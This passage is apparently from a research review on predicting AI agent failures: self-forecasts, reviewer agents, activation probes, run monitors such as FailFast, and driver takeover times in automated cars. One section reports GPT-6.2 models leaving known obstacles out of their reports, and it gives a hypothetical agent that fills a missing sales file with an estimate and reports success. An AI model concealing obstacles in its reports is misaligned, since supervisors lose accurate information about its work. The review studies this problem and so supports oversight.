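| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

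The intervals are wide because each model solved only 22 to 35 of the 100 tasks. Only one of them lies wholly above 0.5.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patches, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact name that it could not look up. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is plausible, but the differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all worked on the same 100 tasks.

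As the agents worked, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". It was not a useful warning because confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts, by an average of 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. At the halfway point, the AUROC was 0.51 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude. Gemini's rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

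The longest attempts took about 15 minutes, so a warning a quarter of the way through could have left a supervisor around 11 minutes to step in. That is far more time than any driver gets, but the supervisor would have had little reason to trust the warning.

### Asking for bugs

Instructing reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average forecast for all three models. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return a new kind of book identifier, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged the one-line addition sensible and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

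A reviewer can lower the average forecast in two ways. Taking 12 points off every forecast improves calibration but not the AUROC, so a supervisor with time to check ten patches would still pick the same ten. If the reviewer instead takes more off the forecasts for patches that turn out to be wrong, the ranking improves and the supervisor finds more of the bad ones.

When GPT was asked to look for bugs, its forecasts fell by almost the same amount for patches that worked (11 points) as for patches that failed (12 points), and its AUROC did not improve. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues reduced that gap to 0.01 without a bug search by applying Platt scaling, which uses records of past outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. But corrected forecasts with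 an AUROC of 0.58 must nearly all lie close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%. A manager could use them to estimate how many patches will fail, but they would be of very little help in identifying which ones.

Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Looking for bugs may have helped these models tell which patches were wrong, but with so few successes, the differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). The bug-hunting review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

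Asking several models instead of one would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about a task's success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A rule that always predicted failure would have been right for 65% to 78% of the tasks, depending on the model.

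### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

Claude models became more confident as they worked in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, but Claude's confidence fell steeply in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work whether it would succeed. The agent gave its forecast in the same conversation as its plans and explanations. An agent that has just written that it has found the cause of a fault may well then give a high probability of fixing it. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent, which read the attempt as someone else's work.

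The instructions also pushed the agents' estimates in different directions. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that 70 tool calls were more than it strictly needed, and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with its remaining calls. Kaddour and colleagues told the forecasting agent to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Any long attempt at a hard task contains some false starts, so an agent that looks for confusion will usually find it.

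The forecasts also came at different moments. Kaddour and colleagues took their last mid-attempt forecast 75% of the way through, when the patch was often unfinished. Barkan and colleagues' averages for later steps include the final forecasts of agents that had already submitted their work, and an agent tends to submit when it considers the job done. Timing can make a large difference, since the same Claude model, on the same attempts, gave an average forecast of 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% for the finished patch.

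Finally, the tasks in the second experiment were harder, and the two experiments had no Claude model in common. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would need to ask both kinds of forecaster about the same attempts, in the same words and at the same moments. Until then, a rise or fall in confidence during a task is weak evidence about how the task is going.

### Forecasts from newer agents

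Both experiments tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. The agents had to answer difficult questions using a search engine and a web-page reader, with at most 80 tool calls. They stated their confidence at every step.

Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. By the end, average confidence had dropped to 65%. So confidence can fall even when the agent doing the task makes the forecast, at least on search tasks.

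The ranking was poor until the final step. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through an attempt, still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues also tried measures based on the probabilities that the model assigns to each word it writes, and combinations of several measures. None of these did better than stated confidence at any stage.

This is partly because the agents often gave up one line of search and started another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, they switched at least once in 87% of attempts, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps as it tried different combinations of search terms. At the fifth step it found the right man, and its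 confidence rose to 85%. A supervisor who stopped every attempt when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

The correlation between confidence and success rose from below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it. This can't help a supervisor much during the attempt, because nobody knows yet whether the latest switch will be the last. The halfway point is also known only once the attempt is over.

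The next table shows what a warning based on stated confidence would do in 100 attempts, of which 62 fail and 38 succeed. The numbers are approximate because they come from averages across all the models and sets of questions.

| Time of warning | Warn if confidence is below | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway | 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
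| Final step | 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
| Final step | 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

Halfway through, the stricter threshold catches nearly every failure, but only because it flags nearly every attempt. At the final step, it catches three-quarters of the failures and flags few successes. By then the agent has settled on its answer, so the warning detects a failure rather than predicting one, which is still useful if nobody has acted on the answer yet. Li and colleagues compared two ways of using stated confidence. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell too low during an attempt. The other let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90%. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers for both models and on all three sets of questions.

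Restarting works for web searches because a failed search does no harm. But an agent that has deleted a customer's records or sent a wrong invoice can't undo the damage by restarting, so a warning at the final step comes too late.

Tasks in which an agent's actions change its environment may also be easier to forecast. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. Halfway through, the forecasts had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents switched approach less often on these tasks, perhaps because each command can alter files and so limit what the agent can do next. But Kaddour and colleagues also used coding tasks, and for two of their three models the forecasts at the halfway point were no better than chance. The range of task difficulty could explain some of the gap. If a collection mixes very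 easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, a forecaster can reach a high AUROC by telling them apart, without noticing how the attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also distinguishes recognising difficulty from real foresight.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a related weakness in the two models, which were released in November 2026. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that both models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but finds this less reassuring because GPT-6 Astra had already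 seemed "pretty misaligned".

Leaving out a known obstacle is different from making a bad forecast. Suppose an agent must compile a company's first-quarter sales from three monthly files. Before opening the folder, it gives itself a 95% chance of success, which is reasonable if the files are usually there. It then finds that the March file is missing, fills the gap with an estimate based on February, and reports that the work is complete. The forecast was honest, though it turned out wrong, but the report leaves out the missing file, which the agent had already discovered and which appears in its own record.

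Inaccurate forecasts and omissions from final reports also need different tests. Researchers need many tasks with known outcomes to evaluate forecasts, because a single failure can't show that a 95% estimate was too high. But they can establish an omission from one attempt by comparing the final report with the record of tool calls. OpenAI treats such omissions as a question of honesty, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists a test called "Blocker Deception" among those on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

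An agent that promptly reports an obstacle can give the same benefit as a forecast, without estimating a probability. If the agent finds at step 5 of 60 that the March file is missing and says so immediately, somebody can supply the file before the agent builds the rest of its work on a guess. The report can still be a false alarm, because the agent might have found another copy by itself, and a supervisor who received a message about every failed command would soon stop reading them. But if the agent mentions the missing file only at the end, the company loses 55 steps of warning, and if it never does, the company may first learn of the problem from a wrong figure in the accounts.

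## Training agents and monitors to foresee an agent's failure

Untrained agents usually overestimate their chances, and most are poor at telling in advance which attempts will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara tests whether rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts teaches it to make them. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It does household chores in ALFWorld, plays adventure games in TextWorld and buys products from a simulated shop in WebShop, all of which are simple text environments. After each action, the agent states its chance of completing the task as a number from 0 to 100.

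### Rewarding an accurate forecast

Rewarding a forecast requires knowing how the attempt ended. In live training, the agent makes six attempts at each task, and the outcome of each attempt becomes the label for every step in it. If two of the six succeed, every forecast in those two should have been high and every forecast in the other four low. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), already needs repeated attempts because it reinforces behavior that earns more reward than the group's average, so the labels require no extra attempts.

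If *c* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier reward is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an agent has a 30% chance of success, the best forecast is 30%.

| Stated confidence | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
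|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

For a true probability *p*, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The agent controls only the last term, which costs it nothing when *c* equals *p*.

A reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*| lacks this property. In the same example, the agent would earn 0.58 on average by stating 30% and 0.70 by stating 0%, so it would learn to state 0% whenever its chance was below one half. Hathidara tried six reward formulas, including this one, on recorded WebShop attempts, and all gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. Without any reward for forecasting, the AUROC was 0.56. But AUROC measures only ranking, so it wouldn't reveal distorted probabilities.

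### What step count alone can predict

Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts, only one per task. The table gives the AUROC on new recordings, where each step counts as a success if the attempt it belongs to succeeded.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step count and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
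| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from a simple formula that uses only how many steps the agent has taken and how much it has written. This formula beats the trained agent in two of the three environments. If successful attempts usually take 12 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 50, for example, any step after the 20th almost certainly belongs to a failure, so predicting that failure doesn't require a language model.

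Training did add some information. When Hathidara removed the part of the trained confidence that step count and length could explain, the rest had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. The WebShop figures are the least certain because they rest on about 20 successes.

Operators who can see the model's word probabilities may not need this training. Hathidara measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words before the training, which indicates how undecided it was. This measure had an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, better than the trained confidence. Its AUROC was 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop.

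In live training on ALFWorld, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. About 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but because failed attempts last longer, only about 6% of its steps came from successful attempts. Stating 6% at every step would therefore have reduced the error almost to zero, and the agent's average confidence did fall during training, from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

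The first three steps are a fairer test, because step count alone barely predicts failure there. The AUROC over those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. The training did not noticeably change the agent's performance on the tasks.

### Task difficulty and foresight about one attempt

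A good early forecast may reflect only how hard the task is. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

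Such a predictor can help choose tasks, but not decide whether to interrupt an attempt under way. Comparing only attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of progress. A predictor that can still rank those attempts by their likelihood of failure has foresight about the particular attempt.

By this test, Hathidara's agent learned mainly which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before the environment had responded to any action, its AUROC rose with training from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But its first-step forecasts remained no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no clear gain for any version of the reward. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful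 and failed attempts, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

In TextWorld, forecasts made early in a task improved, but Hathidara could not establish whether the forecasting reward was responsible, because a control agent trained without it did about as well. In live WebShop training, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, which was too few successes to test its foresight. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed a small overall gain in ALFWorld that could have been due to chance.

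Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same pattern in much larger collections of attempts. They trained predictors on each agent's actions and the responses it received, then tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for about 80,000 coding attempts by three Llama 3 models.

| Turns observed | AUROC with all tasks mixed | AUROC within the same task |
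|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In another collection, of 67,000 attempts by the more capable Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50, or chance level, from two turns to twenty. The usual AUROC does not show this because it compares every success with every failure, and more than 99.9% of those pairs in the collections the researchers studied came from different tasks or different models.

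They also measured the effect of using checkpoints such as "25% of the way through", which can be located only after an attempt has ended. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but only 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns, with about as much of the attempt visible.

### Reading a model's activations

A forecast can come from an agent's activations instead of its written output. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict success or failure from those numbers.

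Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations at the end of the question, before it had written any of its answer. On math problems, the probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 with brief reasoning to 0.70 with medium reasoning and 0.64 with long reasoning, while the share of correct answers rose from 87% to 92%. With long reasoning, a more flexible probe reached 0.76, recovering most of the loss. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find or lose the solution after the probe's forecast.

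Part of the signal is in the wording of the question. On coding problems, the probe scored 0.91 for one small model, but a classifier that used only word frequencies in the question scored 0.86. Lugoloobi and colleagues still used the forecasts to send each mathematical problem to a suitable model, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. However, these were single questions, with no tools and no environment that could change.

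*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, as they acted as agents in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects. In TextCraft, the probe predicted failure after one round with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In WebShop, the smallest model's probe scored only 0.59 after one round but 0.90 after three. Predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round.

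Ruan and colleagues used the probes to decide whether to stop an attempt after each of the first six rounds. A successful attempt has to pass every check, so wrongful stops can add up. If each of two checks wrongly stops 2% of the attempts that would succeed, together they stop 2% to 4%, depending on how many they both stop. The researchers therefore limited the total share of successes lost and searched for the best way to divide that limit among the rounds. With a target of losing at most 10% of successes, stopping early reduced the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and environment. With a 5% target, the reduction was 14% to 45%.

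An engineer needs many past successes to verify a strict limit on the share of successes that the checks stop. If the checks stop none of *n* successful attempts, the engineer can be 95% confident that the checks let through at least a share 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> of all successes. Verifying a limit of 5% takes 59 successes, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

The probes may still have been recognising hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues tested them on tasks from outside their training data, but a probe can learn features that hard tasks share. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked this with two coding models that had attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. When they compared attempts at the same task, their probes had an average AUROC of 0.51 over the first ten turns. For one of the models, the test could have detected an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, so a strong signal is unlikely but a weak one is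 possible. When they pooled attempts across all tasks, a formula that used only the length of the attempt beat the best probe at every stage.

The recorded attempts came from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which probes a coding agent's activations to study how far ahead they encode the program it will write. The activations could in principle encode the agent's next edit without encoding whether it will solve the problem.

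### Monitors that judge a partial run

Probes need the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't share, but a separate monitor needs only the record of what the agent has done. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built one called FailFast from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates the chance of failure. They trained it on the final outcomes of past runs and on how many of the required tests the unfinished code would have passed at each point. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100 steps.

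The test consisted of 500 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software problems from earlier experiments. 333 runs succeeded and 167 failed. The table compares FailFast with a rule that uses only the number of steps. The counts of stopped runs were calculated from the published percentages.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Monitor | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Tokens saved |
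|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FailFast | 51 | 16 | 20.4% |
| 5% | Step count | 33 | 16 | 11.4% |
| 25% | FailFast | 114 | 80 | 49.0% |
| 25% | Step count | 85 | 79 | 33.7% |

Reading the agent's work clearly improves on only counting its steps. FailFast also worked on models that were not in its training data, though less well. At the 5% setting, it caught 23% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures and saved 16% of the tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and they largely determine the cost of a run.

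Stopping a run saves money but doesn't complete the task, so Wang and colleagues also tried restarting the stopped runs. At the 25% setting, restarting from scratch turned about 23 of the 114 failures into successes. But it also lost about 22 of the 80 runs that would have succeeded if FailFast hadn't stopped them, for a net gain of one solved task. The researchers then gave the restarted agent the code edits from its stopped run, which it could inspect and use or discard. This turned about 33 failures into successes and lost only seven successes, raising the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. The whole procedure used 44% more tokens than letting every run finish.

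Wang and colleagues tested an existing method in which a stronger model watches the agent during its run and suggests corrections, with mixed results. The method raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. So a false alarm can do harm even if nobody stops the run, because the advice may distract an agent that was on the right track.

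### When stopping early pays

Whether to stop a run depends on how else the remaining tokens could be used. Suppose a typical attempt uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time. After 20,000 tokens, finishing the current attempt will take another 80,000. If those tokens would otherwise go to new attempts, they would produce 0.4 successes on average, so stopping is worthwhile only if the current attempt's chance of success has fallen below 40%. The output of a monitor that can barely distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail will seldom justify an estimate that low.

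Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding attempts to find how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. They compared strategies by how many tasks each solved within a fixed token budget. Using a monitor to stop attempts after five turns solved more tasks than choosing tasks well only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

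This is consistent with the savings that Wang and colleagues report. FailFast waits for 20 steps, by which time there is more evidence about the attempt, and its savings don't depend on finding a better use for the tokens. An operator who only wants a lower bill may accept losing 16 successes in 333. If every task must eventually be solved, the operator also has to count the cost of retrying those 16.

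A monitor can do much better if it has data from other attempts at the same task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents a monitor that represents an agent's whole attempt, including its actions and the environment's responses, as a vector. The monitor compares the vector's distance from the average of past successes at that task with its distance from the average of past failures. With about 33 past attempts per task, its within-task AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.95 on customer service, function-calling and medical tasks.

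Those figures are for completed attempts, so they show only that the record contains enough information to judge the outcome. A version of the monitor that ran during attempts made a prediction only when it was at least 90% confident. It stopped 45% of customer service attempts early, was right about 84% of them and saved 20% of the steps. On the medical tasks, its predictions were close to chance. The method suits agents that repeat similar tasks, such as routine refunds, better than agents that face new problems, such as unfamiliar software faults.

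Gill and colleagues also used their monitor to reduce the computation needed to train an agent. They stopped attempts whose outcome the monitor could predict and used the prediction as the reward. One setting saved 47% of the computation, but the trained agent solved 31.9% of new tasks instead of 35.0%. The most cautious setting saved 10% with no measurable loss in performance.

### Task length as an outside predictor

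A manager can also forecast success before the agent starts, from how long the task would take a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, fits a logistic curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *β* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty, and the agent itself may need far more or less time.

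Take an invented agent with a time horizon of four hours and a *β* of 0.7:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A manager who wants an 80% success rate should give this agent tasks of up to one hour, not four. The forecast depends on an accurate estimate of how long a task would take a human. If a task that seems to need four hours really needs eight, the chance of success is 33% instead of 50%. The curve also depends on the tasks used to fit it, so one fitted to programming may be wrong for bookkeeping. If an agent solves nearly every task in the collection, its time horizon is longer than the longest task and has to be extrapolated.

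Because the curve gives every attempt at a task the same chance of success, its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. The curve can still help with choosing tasks, as other measures of difficulty can. In one collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, the creators had sorted the tasks into three levels of difficulty, and agents failed 31% of attempts at the easiest level, 71% at the middle one and 96% at the hardest. A predictor given only a task's level and subject had an AUROC of 0.83 with all tasks mixed, higher than that of predictors that monitored the agent's work.

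The researchers also measured how much such knowledge helps an agent with a limited budget. With 2 million tokens, an agent that worked through 500 coding tasks in order solved 53. When the program used another model's past results to favour tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they would use, the agent solved 162. That is close to the 173 it solved when the program was given the agent's own success rate on every task. All the strategies that considered token use were given each task's average use in advance, which a real operator would not have.

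### Whether more capable agents are more predictable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Each agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded after finishing the task, so the ratings are not forecasts.

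Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in the Claude family. AUROC generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the tests. Of the original 50 τ-bench tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. An agent that solves such a task and reports success looks overconfident because the test marks the attempt as a failure. Calibration improved markedly when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

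They also measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If *p* is its success rate on a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low even in recent models. If an agent were perfectly consistent, a supervisor could predict the result of every attempt just by knowing which tasks the agent can do. The less consistent the agent is, the more the supervisor needs to forecast each attempt individually.

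Failures may be harder to foresee in stronger agents. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the more capable the model, the harder it was to predict from its early behaviour which attempts at a task would fail. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. One possible explanation is that weak agents often fail visibly, for instance by repeating a command that doesn't work, whereas a strong agent's failed attempt can look competent until the final test.

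## How long drivers need to take over

The driver of a self-driving car has seconds to respond to a warning, while the supervisor of a coding agent may have minutes. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments to measure how long drivers take to take over, nearly all in simulators. The results depend on how urgent the takeover was and which part of it the researchers timed.

### The steps of a takeover

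Suppose a driver is reading messages on a phone when the car requests a takeover. The driver then goes through six steps:

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears, sees or feels the request | First eye movement away from the phone |
| Put down the other task | Puts the phone away and moves hands and feet to the controls | Time until the hands touch the wheel |
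| Look | Looks at the road and the mirrors | Time until the first look at each |
| Understand | Works out what is wrong and what to do about it | Nothing directly |
| Act | Brakes or steers deliberately | Takeover time, which ends here |
| Steady the car | Completes the manoeuvre and settles into a lane | Peak braking and steering, position in the lane |

Takeover time includes the time the driver spends on the first four steps, but it doesn't show whether the driver completed them. A driver who brakes hard after one second without checking the mirrors scores very well on this measure. The sixth step isn't included in takeover time and has to fit into the takeover buffer.

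Definitions of takeover time also differ slightly. The British standards body BSI (2023) ends it at the driver's "significant intentional intervention", which can include pressing a button to switch the automation off. Liang and colleagues count only deliberate steering or braking. If a driver presses the button after one second and first steers after four, the takeover time is one second by BSI's definition and four by Liang and colleagues'.

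How quickly drivers take over and how well they do it can depend on different things. For the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulator. Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings pressed the button and looked at the road sooner. How smoothly they then steered and braked depended more on their spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded what the situation demanded.

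### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. One of the fastest experiments tested how quickly people can respond. Participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so the result reflects how long people choose to take when nothing is urgent. Across all the studies, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

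Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by comparing conditions within the same study. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
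| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

Watching a film on the car's built-in display delays the driver much less than using a handheld phone. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend banning handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible. Age had no clear effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over more readily or by paying less attention to the non-driving task.

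The averages are probably too low for everyday driving, partly because practice shortens takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car rarely requests a takeover gets little practice. Researchers also left out participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time to average.

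Takeover times on real roads can be quite different. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers during test drives by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the paper's average of these means is 1.14 seconds. But a test driver's job is to watch the car, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

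### Five seconds compared with seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how much difference two extra seconds make. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees worked on a visual task while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. A vehicle ahead hid an accident in their lane, then swerved away as the car requested a takeover. At that moment, half the drivers were five seconds from the accident and the other half were seven seconds away. They could stop or move into the empty middle lane. Another 17 people drove the same route manually and met the accident without a warning sound.

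The table gives the results for the 28 automated and 13 manual drives the researchers analysed. The takeover times are those Liang and colleagues list for the experiment.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mean takeover time | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

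Drivers given seven seconds began to act about 0.8 seconds later than those given five, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Their manoeuvres were somewhat gentler, but with so few drivers the difference could easily be due to chance. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

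Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers who had five seconds in total, yet they braked and steered more violently. Somebody returning from another task has to find out what is around them, which the manual drivers already knew, and two extra seconds were not enough to make up for that.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Drivers resume control more slowly for a less urgent event, such as a motorway exit, than for an accident. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people drove an automated car in a simulator, once while monitoring it and once while reading a newspaper. The car prompted them to hand over or resume control when there was no emergency, and they took longer to resume control when they had been reading. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer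 and colleagues, summarises the difference from urgent takeovers as a median of 2.1 to 3.5 extra seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

Drivers don't strictly need all of this extra time. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who are not in a hurry check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take control. These are good habits, but a time budget based on emergency reactions leaves no time for them.

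Takeover times also varied greatly between drivers. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a press release on the study, advises designers to consider the whole range of times instead of the average. It adds that the takeover requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. Participants therefore knew that another would come soon, which probably made them faster than a driver who had been watching a film for an hour.

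### How long the steering takes to settle

Drivers still need time to stabilise their steering after they first turn the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied this period in a simulator where the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless-car project, reports that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering at 70 mph, however the handover came about. In that time the car travels more than a kilometre.

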